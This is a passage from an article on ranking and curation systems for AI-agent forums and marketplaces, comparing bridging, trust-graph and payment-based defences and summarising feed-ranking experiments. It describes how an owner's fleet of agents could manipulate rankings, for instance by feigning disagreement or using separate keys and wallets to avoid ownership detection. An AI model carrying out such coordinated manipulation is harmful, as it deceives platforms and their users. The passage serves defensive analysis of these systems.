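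The numbers in the two studies differ so much because the attacks have different aims. Fewer than ten accounts may lift one well-chosen note, but suppressing a whole category takes a sizeable share of all raters. X's data included about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be more than 57,000 accounts. A large drop in published notes on one side might also expose the group.

Bridging can keep many helpful notes from appearing even when nobody cheats. In most of Truong and colleagues' simulations with honest raters, more than 40% never appeared. They also cite an analysis of X that found only 8.3% of notes were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. Moltbook posts get almost all their upvotes on the first day, so a front page that waited 26 hours for agreement would mostly show old posts.

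A forum for agents would also have trouble telling which accounts disagree. On X, 37% of ratings are "not helpful", which gives the system plenty of evidence, but Moltbook's agents hardly ever downvote. A system could try to infer viewpoints from upvotes alone, but that is weaker evidence, since an agent that didn't upvote a post may not have seen it.

Agents are also good at pretending to disagree. A human group needs people who can vote convincingly as their opponents for weeks, while an owner of ten agents can give five one set of opinions and five another, and have them vote accordingly until the owner needs all ten to vote together. Neither study tested this with AI agents. If it works, bridging would mainly filter out careless groups and honest agents that happen to think alike.

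### Rankings built for agents

Some researchers have designed rankings for markets and knowledge bases used by AI agents. *TrustFlow* (2026) ranks agents by endorsements from other agents, and gives less weight to an endorsement if shared access keys, payment wallets or registration details suggest that both agents have the same owner. In a test with 50 agents, two malicious ones made 148 indiscriminate endorsements but ranked only 39th and 42nd. That is mildly encouraging, but a test with two malicious agents can't show how the system handles a large group endorsing its own members. A careful owner would also use separate keys and wallets, making shared ownership harder to detect.

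*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain, limits how much influence each new identity has. It acknowledges that this isn't enough when identities are almost free to create. If a new account's vote counts for a twentieth of an established one's, 200 new accounts have the same influence as ten established ones.

A provider's rating can also depend on which buyer is looking at it. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates providers of services to agents by tracing payments outward from providers that the buyer already uses. Like SumUp, the voting system described earlier, this makes fake accounts useless unless they are connected to someone the buyer trusts.

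Ramji and colleagues tested three versions on records of 66 million payments, with simulated attackers targeting 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost attackers 20% of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating collaborative filtering. The payments averaged about nine cents, so 20% may not be much money yet, but the cost would rise with the amount at stake. The approach should also work well in other marketplaces where agents pay each other. It is less useful on a forum, where agents have no payments to trace. A new buyer would also have few trusted connections to start from.

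### Side effects

Changing a ranking affects ordinary accounts as well as coordinated ones. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a network of 500 AI agents, which had the profiles of American survey respondents and ran mostly on GPT-4o mini. Each agent saw five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from other accounts. The researchers then changed the feed or the information shown with it in six ways, and ran each version five times. The simulation had no coordinated group, but the results give some idea of how far a post's early lead can grow.

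| Version | Most reposts for one post | Average reposts | Most followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 243 | 1.1 | 203 |
| Newest posts first | 57 | 1.1 | 56 |
| Less-reposted posts first | 121 | 1.2 | 132 |
| More posts from the other party | 181 | 1.1 | 188 |
| Constructive posts first | 180 | 1.1 | 168 |
| Repost and follower counts hidden | 169 | 1.4 | 190 |
| Biographies hidden | 200 | 1.0 | 192 |

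Showing the newest posts first cut the top post's reposts by about three quarters, because popularity no longer led to more exposure. But it also strengthened the link between how partisan users were and how much influence they had. That link was weak in the original runs, with correlations of about 0.1, and nearly absent in one of the five. A chronological feed also rewards frequent posting, which is easy for agents that can post all day.

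Hiding the counts removes social proof but leaves the ranking unchanged. When the counts were hidden, the most popular post got fewer reposts, but agents became less selective. Reposts rose from 52.5% to 58.6% of their posts and reposts combined, and they followed accounts more readily. The agents' explanations suggest that they had used follower counts to judge who was worth following. Hiding the counts could therefore help or hurt a coordinated group. Agents would no longer see its inflated count, but they might more readily share whatever the ranking shows them.

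Putting constructive posts first weakened the link between partisanship and influence and slightly increased connections between the parties. It also made attention a little more unequal overall, because a few posts scored very highly. Software judged the text of the posts, so this is a different kind of bridging from Community Notes, which is based on who agrees.

Larooij and Törnberg's results suggest that unequal attention comes more from ranking algorithms than from how people share posts and follow each other. Half of each original feed consisted of popular posts, and replacing those with recent ones sharply reduced the inequality. Larooij and Törnberg still conclude that social media's problems may come more from sharing and following than from ranking.

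In a field experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Across five alternative rankings, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and a measure of user experience worsened by 0.038. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more per day on X.

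One of the five rankings replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Unlike the others, it reduced the time people spent on X. Because the model's predictions were based on the posts themselves, planted votes wouldn't affect them. A group could instead tailor its posts to the model, much as El and Zou trained agents to appeal to a simulated audience. Stray and colleagues didn't test manipulation.

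Simulations with AI agents can sometimes predict how people will react to a changed feed. Li and colleagues, who ran the simulation of X, compared the effect of adding news posts with the results of a similar experiment on people. The effects went in the same direction and were similar in size relative to the amount of news added. Li and colleagues didn't make that comparison for moving posts up the feed, which had by far the largest effect on the agents.
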